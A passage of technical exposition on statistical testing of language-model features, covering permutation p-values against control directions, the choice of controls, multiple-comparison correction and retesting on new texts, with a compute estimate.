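$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : S_k \ge S\}}{K + 1}$$

indicates how often an arbitrary removal does at least as much. Noise that accumulates over the window accumulates in the controls as well, so only a feature with an unusually large total gets a small $p$. The same comparison for the largest single effect would catch a feature like B, whose one big effect could disappear in the background of a long window.

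The result depends on the choice of control vectors. Random directions may disturb the model less than real features do, which would make many features look special. The directions of other features active at the same token are a stricter test, since some of those features will have later effects of their own. If a feature has a larger later effect than the random directions but not than the other features, its effect is probably real but unremarkable.

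A 5% cutoff would let about 820 of 16,384 features pass by luck, even if none of them did more than the controls. Cho and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction in their own tests to limit the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The correction requires very small values of $p$, but with 20 controls $p$ can't be below 1/21, so the researcher would have to pool controls of similar length from many features.

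Retesting the passing features on new texts is simpler. If the 820 passed because of chance variation between texts, only about 41 would pass again. With ten texts per feature and 20 controls per text, the first round would take about 3.4 million forward passes on short texts, a large but feasible job for a model with 2 billion parameters.
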